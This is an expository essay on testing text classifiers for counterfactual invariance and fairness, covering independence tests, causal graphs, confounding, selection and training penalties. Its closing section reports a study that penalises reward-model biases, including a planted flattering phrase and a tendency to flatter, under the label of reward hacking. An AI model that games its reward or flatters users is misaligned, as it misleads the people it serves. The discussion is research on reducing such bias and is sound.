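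Conditional independence is a property of the observed distribution, so an auditor can overcome this obstacle to testing it by assuming, for instance, that critics with nearly the same average score behave in nearly the same way. No such smoothness assumption would reveal how each critic's two possible reviews pair up, so the steady and switching processes would remain indistinguishable.

Shah and Peters propose a test called the generalised covariance measure, which works as follows.

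1. Predict f's score from S, and separately predict Z from S.
2. For each review, multiply the two prediction errors.
3. Check whether the average product differs from 0 by more than chance would explain.

The test is valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of reviews. Even then, if comedies raise the score for generous critics and lower it equally for harsh ones, the products of the residuals can average to 0 and the test will miss the effect.

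He and his colleagues doubt that cases like the thirtieth decimal place explain why such tests often fail in practice. They attribute false alarms mainly to errors in the regressions, which leave some of the influence of S in both sets of prediction errors and make the two sets look related. They also find that tuning a test to detect dependence in particular regions of S makes it more powerful but can increase false alarms. This matters to the auditor because failure is the only result that settles anything about invariance, and an invariant model could fail simply because a regression fitted badly.

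### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Fairness researchers call independence of f(X) and Z demographic parity, and independence given Y equalized odds. For a yes-or-no prediction, equalized odds means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group. Counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute, so by Veitch and colleagues' theorem it implies either demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure.

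Kusner and colleagues described counterfactual fairness as a "counterfactual analog of demographic parity". Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, go further and argue that the two are basically equivalent. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if a person's hidden characteristics are independent of the protected attribute. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and define the hidden characteristic as its prediction, which parity makes independent of the attribute. A new predictor that outputs this characteristic is counterfactually fair, because in their model changing the attribute does not change the characteristic.

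Silva, who co-wrote the original proposal, rejects this second argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), on the grounds that it treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. In the counterexample, the attribute is binary and unconfounded, and a person's two potential scores, one for each value of the attribute, are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The prediction is the number of standard deviations by which the person's actual score lies above or below their own group's average, so it satisfies demographic parity by design. But if someone's prediction is 1.5, their prediction with the other attribute value would follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The two predictions are certain to agree only if ρ is 1, and ρ cannot be estimated from the data because only one of each person's scores is observed.

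Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their result applies when the analyst may choose the model, so it shows that some causal model would make the predictor fair, just as the steady process is always available when the rates are equal. In the exclusive-or example, the prediction would be a fixed trait of the critic under their construction, although changing the genre would reverse it. An audit concerns the process that actually produced the data, so Silva is right that the two properties are not equivalent.

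Silva adds that parity can guarantee counterfactual fairness if the causal assumptions are strong enough. Suppose the score is X = A + ε, where A is the attribute and ε is a personal trait that stays the same whatever A is. If A and ε are independent and normally distributed, a linear predictor that uses both X and A and satisfies parity can depend only on X − A, which equals ε, so it is counterfactually fair. But if ε could take a different value for each value of A, no experiment would reveal this, and parity would no longer guarantee counterfactual fairness.

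Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, also claim equivalences, but they explicitly assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel and so excludes cases like the exclusive-or example. Under this assumption, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity when the attribute distorts how people record the label, and to equalized odds when the attribute and the label both influence who enters the sample. When the attribute and the other inputs influence who enters, it is equivalent to calibration, meaning that the label is independent of the attribute given the prediction.

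Anthis and Veitch built predictors to be counterfactually fair on income data with a simulated attribute, then checked the matching group measure in each of the three settings. The gaps between groups were at most 0.004. This confirms only that counterfactual fairness implies the group measure. That implication holds without faithfulness, so the experiments do not test the faithfulness assumption.

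Both sides of the dispute accept that, without confounding, unequal rates refute counterfactual fairness. The auditor still has to be clear about which effects count as unfair. Bhadane and colleagues show that the test would apply to the Berkeley admissions figures if nothing confounded sex and admission. In that case, unless chance explained the gap, the lower overall admission rate for women would refute counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. But their definition counts any effect of sex through choice of department as unfair, so the result would not show that the admissions committees discriminated.

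### Words that carry no information

A similar dispute concerns how the words in a text relate to its true label. In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues argued that in language understanding, every simple correlation between an individual feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious, because context can always change what the word contributes. On this view, no word in a good dataset should predict the label by itself. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares this standard with counterfactual invariance, which here means that changing a word would not change the true label, and finds that neither implies the other.

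Eisenstein uses simple sentences that name a food, contain a verb phrase such as "was" or "was not", and end with a description such as "delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the description. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20% of those about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, even though the label is invariant to the food, meaning that replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would never change a sentence's sentiment.

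For the opposite case, suppose positive sentences say "was delicious" or "was not disappointing" equally often, and negative ones say "was disappointing" or "was not delicious" equally often. Neither "not" nor "delicious" then predicts the sentiment by itself, but adding or removing "not" always reverses it. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, with negation and the description in place of genre and taste.

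The words are uninformative about the label only if the foods are equally popular and negation is perfectly balanced, and a more realistic grammar would need many more such coincidences. Since nearly every word will correlate with the label, Eisenstein concludes that finding the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the domain. For example, the correlation between "pizza" and the label could reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi, but "delicious" is unlikely to take on a negative meaning.

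## How a wrong causal graph changes the verdict

Every independence test relies on an assumed causal graph. If the graph is wrong, the auditor can reject an invariant model or pass one that cannot be invariant. So a failed test shows that either the model is not invariant or the graph is wrong, and the auditor can rarely tell which from the corpus.

### Testing the wrong independence

Suppose that model A from the earlier example is invariant to genre. It labels as positive 90% of the reviews of good films and 10% of the reviews of bad films, whatever the genre. The data are anti-causal, because the critics settle on a rating and then write the review. The right test therefore compares the model's labels across genres among films with the same rating, and model A passes it.

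Now suppose an auditor believes that the reviews came before the ratings and that a hidden common cause links genre and rating. This auditor would compare all comedies with all romances, find positive rates of 74% and 26%, and wrongly reject model A. The same auditor would pass model C in this table:

| Rating | Genre | Reviews | Positive labels, model A | Positive labels, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
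| Good | Comedy | 400 | 360 (90%) | 240 (60%) |
| Good | Romance | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Bad | Comedy | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Bad | Romance | 400 | 40 (10%) | 160 (40%) |
| All | Comedy | 500 | 370 (74%) | 250 (50%) |
| All | Romance | 500 | 130 (26%) | 250 (50%) |

Model C labels half of the reviews in each genre positive. But among films with the same rating, it labels comedies positive 30 percentage points less often. Since the ratings came first, changing the genre would alter at least 30% of its predictions, so model C cannot be invariant. It is also less accurate, matching the rating for 66% of reviews, compared with 90% for model A.

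The opposite mistake is to condition on the label when the text came first. Suppose half of all shoe reviews describe the fit, whatever their sentiment. Shoppers rate as helpful 90% of the positive reviews that describe the fit and 60% of the positive reviews that don't. For negative reviews the figures are 40% and 10%, because shoes that attract complaints also attract less generous readers. A model that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review describes the fit is invariant to sentiment, and it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Among the reviews that shoppers rated helpful, however, it predicts "helpful" for 60% of the positive ones (0.9 out of 1.5) and 80% of the negative ones (0.4 out of 0.5), so an auditor who tested within this group would wrongly reject the model.

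Running both tests does not solve the problem. If the auditor accepts a model that passes either one, model C gets through. If the auditor demands both, no useful model can pass. To see why, let r₁ and r₀ be a model's positive rates for good and bad films, and suppose they are the same for both genres, as the test within ratings requires. Then

P(f(X) = 1 | Z = z) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) × P(Y = 1 | Z = z)

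When genre and rating are associated, this can be equal for both genres only if r₁ = r₀, in which case the predictions carry no information about the rating.

### A hidden cause of the attribute and the text

An auditor can get the causal direction between text and label right and still omit a common cause of the attribute and the text. In an earlier example, a harsh newspaper reviewed most of the comedies, which hid the effect of genre. The table gives numbers for that example, with a harsh and a mild newspaper that each publish 400 reviews.

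| Newspaper | Genre | Reviews | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | Comedy | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Mild | Comedy | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Harsh | Romance | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild | Romance | 300 | 180 (60%) |

In total, f labels 200 of the 400 comedy reviews and 200 of the 400 romance reviews positive. An auditor with no record of the newspaper sees a positive rate of 50% for each genre. If the auditor's graph has no common cause of genre and text, the auditor would naturally conclude that setting the genre would leave the share of positive labels unchanged.

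That conclusion is false. If every film were a comedy, each newspaper would still write half of the reviews, and the share would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If every film were a romance, the share would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40%. Changing the genre therefore alters at least 20% of the predictions. The same omission can also make an invariant model appear not to be invariant, as in the earlier example where such a model labelled 68% of comedy reviews and 32% of romance reviews positive.

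In the table, a comedy raises the positive rate by 20 points at both newspapers, which makes the cancellation easy to follow:

observed difference = effect of genre + effect of newspaper × difference in the newspaper's share

0 = 0.2 + (−0.4) × (0.75 − 0.25)

Here the newspaper's effect is that of moving from the mild newspaper to the harsh one, which publishes 75% of the comedy reviews and 25% of the romance reviews. A hidden cause can hide a large effect only if it is strongly related to both the attribute and the prediction. If it shifted the positive rate by at most 10 points, and the share of reviews it affected differed by at most 20 points between the genres, it could hide an effect of at most 2 points. Several weak causes could together hide more.

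### Several graphs fit the same corpus

An auditor cannot always learn the causal graph from the data, because different graphs can imply exactly the same independences, and no independence test can distinguish such graphs. The data can still rule out some graphs, since an association between two variables refutes any graph in which nothing connects them.

Suppose that 80% of negative shoe reviews are about durability and 20% of positive ones are, while the rest are about comfort. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, and f predicts "helpful" for every review about durability. Among reviews on the same subject, sentiment then makes no difference to the prediction. Two stories fit these figures:

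- Sentiment → subject → prediction. Disappointed customers choose to write about durability. Changing their sentiment would change the subject of many reviews, and at least 60% of the predictions would change.
- Sentiment ← subject → prediction. The shop asks some customers about comfort on the first day and others about durability after a year, when the shoes look worse. Changing a customer's sentiment would not change the shop's question, so f could be invariant.

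Both graphs imply only one independence, between prediction and sentiment given the subject. The auditor must not condition on the subject in the first case but must in the second. An auditor can tell which case applies from how the shop collects its reviews, but not from the reviews alone.

The direction between text and label can be just as hard to determine. Any joint distribution of genre, rating and text can be written in two ways:

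P(Z, Y, X) = P(Z, Y) × P(X | Z, Y) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X, Z)

The middle expression describes critics who start with a film and a rating and then write the text. The last describes critics who write the text first and derive the rating from it. (In that case the rating can still depend on genre through a hidden cause, such as the audience for which a film was made.) Both processes can generate the corpus of 1,000 reviews exactly, but they give opposite verdicts on the two models. This table shows the highest agreement rate that each model could have:

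| | Rating before review | Review before rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 52% |
| Model C | 70% | 100% |

Researchers disagree about the causal direction in real reviews. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sentiment classification as a typical anti-causal task, in which the sentiment generates the words. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, argue that both directions occur within the same datasets. They rely on the peak-end rule from psychology, which says that people who judge an experience quickly give most weight to its most intense moment and its end. They score the sentiment of each sentence in a review. If the star rating is closer to the average of all the sentences, they infer that the reviewer weighed the points in writing and then chose the rating. If it is closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one,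 they infer that the rating came first.

By this measure, the text came first in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696 app reviews. These percentages are weak evidence about how people write, because nobody asked the reviewers, and Lyu and colleagues say they could not trace each user's original process. One of their examples also shows that the result can depend heavily on the score of a single sentence. A four-star restaurant review has four warm sentences and ends with a tip to ask for two dipping sauces, which their scorer rated strongly negative (1.60 out of 5). This made the text-first explanation fit much better. If the tip had scored 4.20, like the sentence before it, the two explanations would have fitted almost equally well.

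If a corpus mixes the two processes, neither of the usual tests is valid for all of it. An invariant model could fail the comparison of all comedies with all romances because some critics rated before they wrote, and it could fail the comparison among reviews with the same rating because others wrote first.

*CAFE* includes a case in which the disagreement between graphs can be calculated exactly. Three normally distributed variables, a treatment, a covariate and an outcome, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the other two. There are six possible causal orders, and a suitable linear model for each produces the same data. Raising the treatment by 6 units would raise an individual's outcome by 3 in two of the models, raise it by 2 in one, and leave it unchanged in three. Increasing the dataset from 50 to 1,000 cases reduced the method's average error relative to the correct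 mixture of these answers from 0.46 to 0.09. The correct answer was still a mixture because more data could not distinguish the six models.

Knowledge from outside the data would narrow the set of possible graphs. Suppose the treatment is the attribute, the covariate is the rating and the outcome is f's score. The score must come last, which leaves two possible orders. Changing the attribute raises the score by 3 in one order and by 2 in the other, so the auditor could conclude that f is not invariant without knowing which order is right. This works only because the example has no hidden common causes. Assumptions about the form of the equations can sometimes identify the graph too, but the auditor then has to defend those assumptions.

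Veitch and colleagues argue that the causal direction has to come from knowledge of the domain, and they do not try to infer it from data. Their clearest case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences were told to make each one fit a given label, so the label came first. A review site that collects the star rating before the text would provide similar but weaker evidence. Getting the direction right matters to developers as well as auditors, because training a model to pass the wrong test can make it more sensitive to the attribute.

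### How much hidden confounding would change the answer?

When nobody can rule out a hidden cause, researchers can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it goes back at least to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a version for counterfactual fairness. It works as follows:

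1. Fit a causal model that has no hidden confounding. For each person, calculate the residuals, which are the parts of their data that the model's equations do not explain.
2. Train a predictor on the residuals alone. If the model is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Fit a second model to the same data in which the noise terms of different variables are correlated, up to a chosen limit.
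4. Use the second model to calculate what each person's data would have been with a different protected attribute, and give these data to the original predictor.
5. Average the squared change in the predictions. This is the unfairness that the first model would have missed.

The true correlation cannot be determined from the data, so the researchers repeat the calculation for a range of limits on it and leave experts to judge which are plausible. With two variables, the worst case is at the limit, but with more, the method has to search for it because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if one variable has the same correlation with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, that correlation cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71.

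Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on two datasets, with race as the protected attribute in both. They predicted American law students' first-year grades from college grades and an admission test. Using a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both datasets, unfairness rose as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, levelled off, then rose again near the extreme. For the law students, the plateau ran from a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The researchers suspected that a slight model misfit caused the early rise and that numerical instability caused the late one.

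At every level of confounding, the fair predictor's unfairness was lower than the figures for two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. But the comparison is uneven because, for the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured how far predictions on the real data were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change if a person's race were different.

The experiments also leave out the most dangerous kind of confounding. They allow hidden links between college grades and test scores, but none between race and either of them. In a simple linear model, the links they allow do no harm at all. Let Z be race, G the college grades and L the test score:

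G := aZ + E

L := bZ + cG + kE + V

where E and V are independent of each other and of race. The term kE is the hidden link. Since E = G − aZ, the second equation is the same as

L = (b − ka)Z + (c + k)G + V

An analyst who ignores the link gets the wrong coefficients for race and grades, but the residuals are still E and V. Neither would change if the student's race were different, so a predictor based on them remains fair. The unfairness in the experiments therefore probably came from equations that fit the data imperfectly.

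If race and grades had a hidden common cause, the analyst would estimate some wrong value a′ in place of a. The residual G − a′Z would then equal (a − a′)Z + E, which does change with race. This is the same problem as the unrecorded newspaper, so we can learn little about it from the flat curves.

### Who got into the sample

Selection can create such a link even when the attribute is as good as random in the whole population. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, start from two common assumptions in causal fairness: the noise terms are independent, and the protected attribute shares no cause with the other variables. Together these imply ignorability, which means that X(z) is independent of the actual attribute. Random assignment guarantees this in a trial. Among law school applicants, it would mean that the men who applied,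 had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of grades and test scores as the women who applied.

In an invented example, half of all men and half of all women are diligent. Every diligent person applies to a law school, along with half of the other men and a quarter of the other women. A model reads the applicants' personal statements and accepts those that show diligence, which men and women express in the same way. The model is invariant to sex, but it accepts 67% of the male applicants and 80% of the female ones. An auditor who treated the applicants as a random sample would wrongly conclude that it favours women.

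Fawkes and colleagues prove that a causal model with the two common assumptions can give the right counterfactuals only if ignorability still holds within the selected sample. Ignorability does hold if the sample includes everyone or is chosen at random. Otherwise, it generally holds only if the effects of selection cancel exactly, and the researchers see no reason to expect that in fairness problems.

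Sometimes the data show that ignorability does not hold. The Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, comes from the 1994 US census and is 33% female, while the population was 50.9% female. Women were therefore 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. If ignorability held in the sample, women with any given set of recorded characteristics would have been 0.475 times as likely to be selected as they would have been as men. Since no one's chance of selection can exceed 100%, no group of women could have had more than a 47.5% chance. But by rule, the dataset included everyone in the census who worked, earned more than $100 a year and met a few similar conditions, so women who met these conditions were certain to be included. Ignorability therefore fails, and no model with the two common assumptions can give the right counterfactuals,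 whatever the rest of the true process looks like. Datasets without such a fixed rule may pass this check even if ignorability fails.

Fawkes and colleagues also show that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model satisfies demographic parity in the sample, and they argue that it may have no other fairness property. A truly fair predictor need not satisfy parity in the sample, as the diligence example illustrates. They also describe an applicant who has done well enough to apply to law school despite a disability that halves their study time. Without the disability, this person would probably have been exceptional, but the usual model would predict that they would have been only average.

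Text corpora are often selected samples. Job applications come only from people who thought it worth applying, and forum collections include only posts that moderators left up. If the attribute affects who applies or which posts stay up, the auditor has to include that effect in the graph.

### Is the attribute in the author or in the text?

So far we have assumed that the attribute exists before the text, as a film's genre does. Many text datasets do not record such an attribute, so researchers infer it from the text, which can change the question.

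In MNLI, second sentences that contain a word such as "not" are much more likely to contradict the first sentence. Veitch and colleagues, following earlier work, set Z to 1 if the sentence contains one of a few negation words. They note that this Z is a function of the text but can stand in for the hidden fact of whether the writer intended to use negation. The two readings lead to different counterfactual texts. Suppose the first sentence is about a man asleep on a sofa, and someone asked to contradict it writes "The man is not asleep."

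If Z is the author's intention, the counterfactual text is what the same person would have written to contradict the first sentence without negation, perhaps "The man is dancing." The true label is still "contradiction", so a good classifier should not change its prediction, and invariance is a sensible requirement. If Z is the presence of the word "not", the obvious change is to delete it, which leaves "The man is asleep." The second sentence now follows from the first, so a good classifier must change its prediction, and requiring invariance would be harmful.

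The arrows also point in opposite directions, since an intention affects the text, whereas the text determines whether it contains a certain word. If the auditor uses the word as a stand-in for the intention, an invariant model can fail the test. For example, long sentences are more likely to contain a negation word by accident, so a model that responds to length could appear to respond to negation.

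Researchers can also study the textual reading for its own sake. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that a text classifier associates with a particular label. It removes each feature from texts and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. If the probability of the label falls by more than a set amount, and the fall is statistically significant, it counts the feature as one that the classifier exploits. This requires no graph of how people write, because the edit defines the change. But the result describes only how the classifier responds to those edits, not what the writers would otherwise have written.

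### Imperfect records of the attribute and the label

When an attribute exists outside the text, the auditor may have only a rough record of it. For example, Veitch and colleagues used star ratings as a proxy for sentiment in their experiments on Amazon reviews, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive.

The harm from using a proxy depends on why the proxy is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model predicts "helpful" for 70% of truly positive reviews and 50% of truly negative ones, and 20% of the star ratings in each group are wrong by chance. If the two groups are equally large, the auditor finds that the model predicts "helpful" for 66% of reviews with high ratings and 54% of those with low ratings. The real difference of 20 points has shrunk to 12, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many reviews to detect it. Such random errors weaken the test but don't make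 an invariant model fail it.

Errors in a proxy can create a misleading association with a model's predictions if the errors are related to the text. For example, star ratings are an imperfect proxy for customers' opinions of their shoes, because some customers who love their shoes give one star when the parcel arrives late, and they write about the delivery. If a model predicts "unhelpful" for reviews about delivery, its predictions will be associated with star ratings even if the customer's opinion of the shoes has no effect on them. Late delivery is a hidden common cause of the star rating and the text.

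Even purely random errors in the label can cause false alarms, because the anti-causal test compares cases with the same recorded label. Suppose that 10% of the recorded ratings are wrong, regardless of genre. Most comedies are good, so 97% of those with good recorded ratings are actually good. Most romances are bad, so the figure for them is only 69%. Model A therefore labels 88% of the comedies with good recorded ratings positive, but only 65% of the romances. It would fail the test even though it is invariant and every arrow in the auditor's graph points the right way. The graph is still incomplete, because it treats the recorded rating as the true one.

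Such problems are common in the datasets used to study fairness. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 of them for labels that only stand in for the real outcome, for selection, and for policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges on the loans it approves. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. They then calculated how far fairness measures could be from their true values. Demographic parity was the most robust measure they studied, and measures that depended on the outcome in more complicated ways were more fragile. But an invariant model should usually fail demographic parity on anti-causal data, so this robustness does not make it the right test there.

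### Attributes that come with others

When one attribute of a text varies, other things usually vary with it. Suppose a model predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will return to hospital, and an auditor asks whether it is invariant to the hospital where a doctor wrote the note. A specialist hospital uses its own abbreviations and treats sicker patients. If the data don't record how sick each patient was, a difference in predictions between hospitals could come from the abbreviations or from the severity of illness.

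The auditor could try to measure everything else in the note and compare notes that are otherwise alike. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) studies this approach and evaluates the description of the remaining text on fidelity, which is how well it captures what matters in that text, and overlap, which is whether similar text occurs with each value of the attribute. Improving one tends to worsen the other. If the auditor records only the diagnosis, many notes from other hospitals will match, but they may describe milder cases. If the auditor records every phrase, no note from another hospital will match, because the phrases include the specialist hospital's own abbreviations.

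The method assumes that all confounding is in the text. A doctor's unwritten impression would violate this assumption. Even with a perfect description, the auditor could not tell from the text alone which parts to hold constant. Illness severity affects which hospital treats the patient, so the auditor should condition on it. The hospital determines the abbreviations, so conditioning on them would hide part of the hospital's effect.

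### Attributes too vague to change

Some attributes do not define a specific change to a text. An auditor might ask whether a model would have given the same answer if an email had been more professional, but the writer could have made it more professional by dropping a joke, correcting the spelling or adding a formal greeting. A model might respond to the spelling and ignore the greeting, so the result of the audit depends on which change the auditor has in mind.

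The author's race raises a similar problem. In many countries, race is associated with a person's family education and the neighbourhood they grow up in. The text an author would have written if born a different race depends on whether their upbringing would have been different too. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic left race out of their analysis of selection partly for this reason.

A sceptic can extend the objection to the choice of variables, which comes before any arrows are drawn. No theorem about graphs determines whether professionalism is one variable or five. Each choice allows some causal hypotheses and excludes others, so every causal conclusion depends on a human judgement that cannot be checked mathematically. Software that discovers variables does not avoid this, because somebody still chooses its data and constraints. On this view, the best an auditor can do is describe the attribute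 in plain language, have a fixed language model label texts according to that description, check a sample of the labels by hand, and publish the labelling procedure so that others can dispute it.

Epidemiologists have had a version of this argument about obesity. Miguel Hernán and a colleague argued that its effect on mortality is not well defined, because diet and exercise may affect survival differently even when they lead to the same weight. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that they confuse a state with the means of bringing it about. He argues that a state's effect depends on the processes that respond to it, regardless of what produced it. Tyre pressure, for example, has a definite effect on how bumpy a ride is, even though nobody can change it without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air. Pearl adds that, by Hernán's standard, blood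 pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

This answers the sceptic well when the attribute names a definite state. An auditor who asks about a customer's opinion of some shoes need not say how the opinion would have changed, whether through a better pair or a persuasive friend. It is enough that the opinion affects the text and everything else about the customer stays the same.

But the answer does not help with professionalism, which covers several different states. Pearl accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which would ideally be described by a list of many factors. He also says that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" produces a range of results. For a vague attribute, the auditor could likewise list the possible meanings and judge invariance to each one separately. The choice of list is still a matter of judgement, as the sceptic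 says, but once the auditor has published it, other people can show that the model is not invariant to an item on it.

### What an invariance claim should state

*C3T* (2026), which studies how negativity spreads through social media conversations, states its assumptions unusually clearly. Its counterfactual switches one type of intervention in a thread on or off while holding the original text, the reply structure and the timing fixed. The paper distinguishes this from rewriting or deleting a post, which could change who replies and what they write. It also lists hidden causes that might distort the results, including users' beliefs, their offline experiences and the workings of the platform.

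A claim that a text model is invariant, or has passed a test of invariance, needs the same kind of detail:

- what the attribute is, whether it belongs to the author, the subject or the wording, and what stays fixed when it changes
- how the auditor recorded the attribute and the label, and how often those records are wrong
- whether the text or the label came first, and what evidence from outside the corpus supports this
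- which common causes of the attribute and the text the auditor considered, and which of them the data include
- how texts entered the corpus, and whether the attribute could have affected this
- which variables the auditor conditioned on, and how strong an omitted cause would have to be to reverse the result

A claim about model A might read: "Among films with the same rating, the model labels equal shares of comedies and romances as positive. The critics told us they choose a rating before they write. If that is true, and no unrecorded cause affects both the genre and the text, these figures are consistent with invariance to genre but do not establish it. If the critics write first, the same figures mean that changing the genre would change at least 48% of the predictions."

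## What happened when models were trained to pass the independence tests

Developers can also use an independence test during training, by adding a penalty that grows as the model's outputs for comedies and romances diverge. This trains the model to pass the test. Since a model can pass without being invariant, several research groups then edited texts and checked whether the predictions changed. Some groups had inserted the attribute themselves, so they knew how each text would have read with a different value.

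### How the penalty works

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to minimise

prediction error + λ × MMD

where λ sets how much the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) counts relative to accuracy. The researchers tried values of λ up to 128 and two versions of the penalty. The overall penalty compares all texts that have Z = 0 with all texts that have Z = 1. The within-label penalty makes this comparison separately for each value of the label. The within-label penalty matches anti-causal data, and the overall penalty matches causal-direction data with confounding but no selection.

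### A planted attribute

One experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. From the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of a review, the model predicted whether the customer gave four or five stars. For each review, the researchers used a coin flip, Z, to choose which of two suffixes to attach to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that Z matched the label in only 30% of them, which made the suffixes useful for predicting the label.

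The reviews and ratings were real, but the researchers simulated the attribute, its effect on the text and its association with the rating. They could therefore produce the true counterfactual text for every review by swapping the suffixes, and measure the agreement rate directly. With the within-label penalty, which matches these anti-causal data, the swap changed 1.4% of the predicted labels, and the penalty had little effect on accuracy. With the overall penalty, the swap changed at least 2.8% of the labels, and making the model stable with this penalty greatly reduced its accuracy.

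An agreement rate of 98.6% is strong evidence that the model was nearly invariant to the suffixes. This evidence depends on the simulation, because the researchers could produce the missing texts only by knowing the equation that turned Z into words.

### Swapping adjectives in real reviews

Veitch and colleagues also studied sentiment, using star ratings as a proxy. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether a product had the category tag "Clothing". In the causal-direction task, it predicted whether readers had found the review helpful. The researchers controlled how strongly sentiment was associated with the clothing label by selecting a subset of the reviews. For the helpfulness label, they did this by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful.

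The models were tested on text in which positive adjectives had been replaced with random negative ones from a list, and negative adjectives with positive ones. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to these swaps. In the clothing task, the overall penalty made them more sensitive.

A likely reason is that 30% of the positive training reviews and 70% of the negative ones were about products with the tag, so an accurate, invariant model would predict the tag more often for negative reviews. A model can remove this difference only by recognising clothing less well or by treating positive and negative reviews of the same kind of product differently.

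The reviews in this experiment were real, but the researchers made the edited versions by a mechanical rule. The results therefore support only the claim that the matching penalty makes a model less sensitive to the listed adjectives. They do not establish invariance to sentiment, which can also affect a review's length and content.

### Accuracy when the association changes

Veitch and colleagues also tested the review models on data in which sentiment and the label had a different association. In the training data for the helpfulness task, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones were labeled helpful. The accuracy of models trained without a penalty fell steeply as this association reversed, and was worse than chance when 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were helpful. Models trained with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data,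 but their accuracy fell less when the association changed.

The results were similar on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The researchers divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The within-label penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. When the within-label penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, which made it perfectly invariant but reduced its worst-group accuracy to zero.

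These tests involve no edited texts, so they support only a claim about robustness. Makar and D'Amour's result implies that a model can be robust without being invariant.

### Penalties for reward models

Researchers have since applied the method to reward models, whose ratings developers use to train language models. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Any feature more common among the chosen responses can raise the model's ratings, even if that feature is unrelated to quality.

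Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used an MMD penalty to reduce four such biases. For attributes with many values, such as length, they sorted responses into bins and penalised differences between every pair of bins. They tried an overall penalty and a within-label penalty, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately. They call independence "merely a necessary condition" for counterfactual invariance, but expect that enforcing it may guide the model towards invariance. They preferred this to training on counterfactual responses, which are hard to produce because, for instance, nobody knows exactly what a response would have contained at half its length.

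The table gives some of their results. In every row, a figure closer to zero means less bias.

| Test | No penalty | Overall penalty | Within-label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which all 50 responses contained a planted phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Bias from mentions of price in Yelp reviews | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Bias from mentions of music in film reviews | 13.49 | 9.52 | 2.86 |
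| Discrimination when the prompt states age, race and gender | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Discrimination when a name implies race and gender | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |

The researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" at the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a language model on the reward model's ratings and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt.

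The within-label penalty probably did better because it matched how the researchers made the data. They started with the labels and added the phrase according to which response was the chosen one. On such data, an accurate, invariant reward model would give high ratings more often to responses with the phrase, just as model A labelled more comedies than romances positive. The overall penalty would discourage this.

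The measure is coarse, however, because it counts a prompt only if all 50 of its responses contain the phrase. A result of 19.78% is therefore possible if anywhere from 20% to 98% of all responses contained it. The prompt template also had the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test therefore measured the model's use of a stock phrase more than its tendency to flatter.

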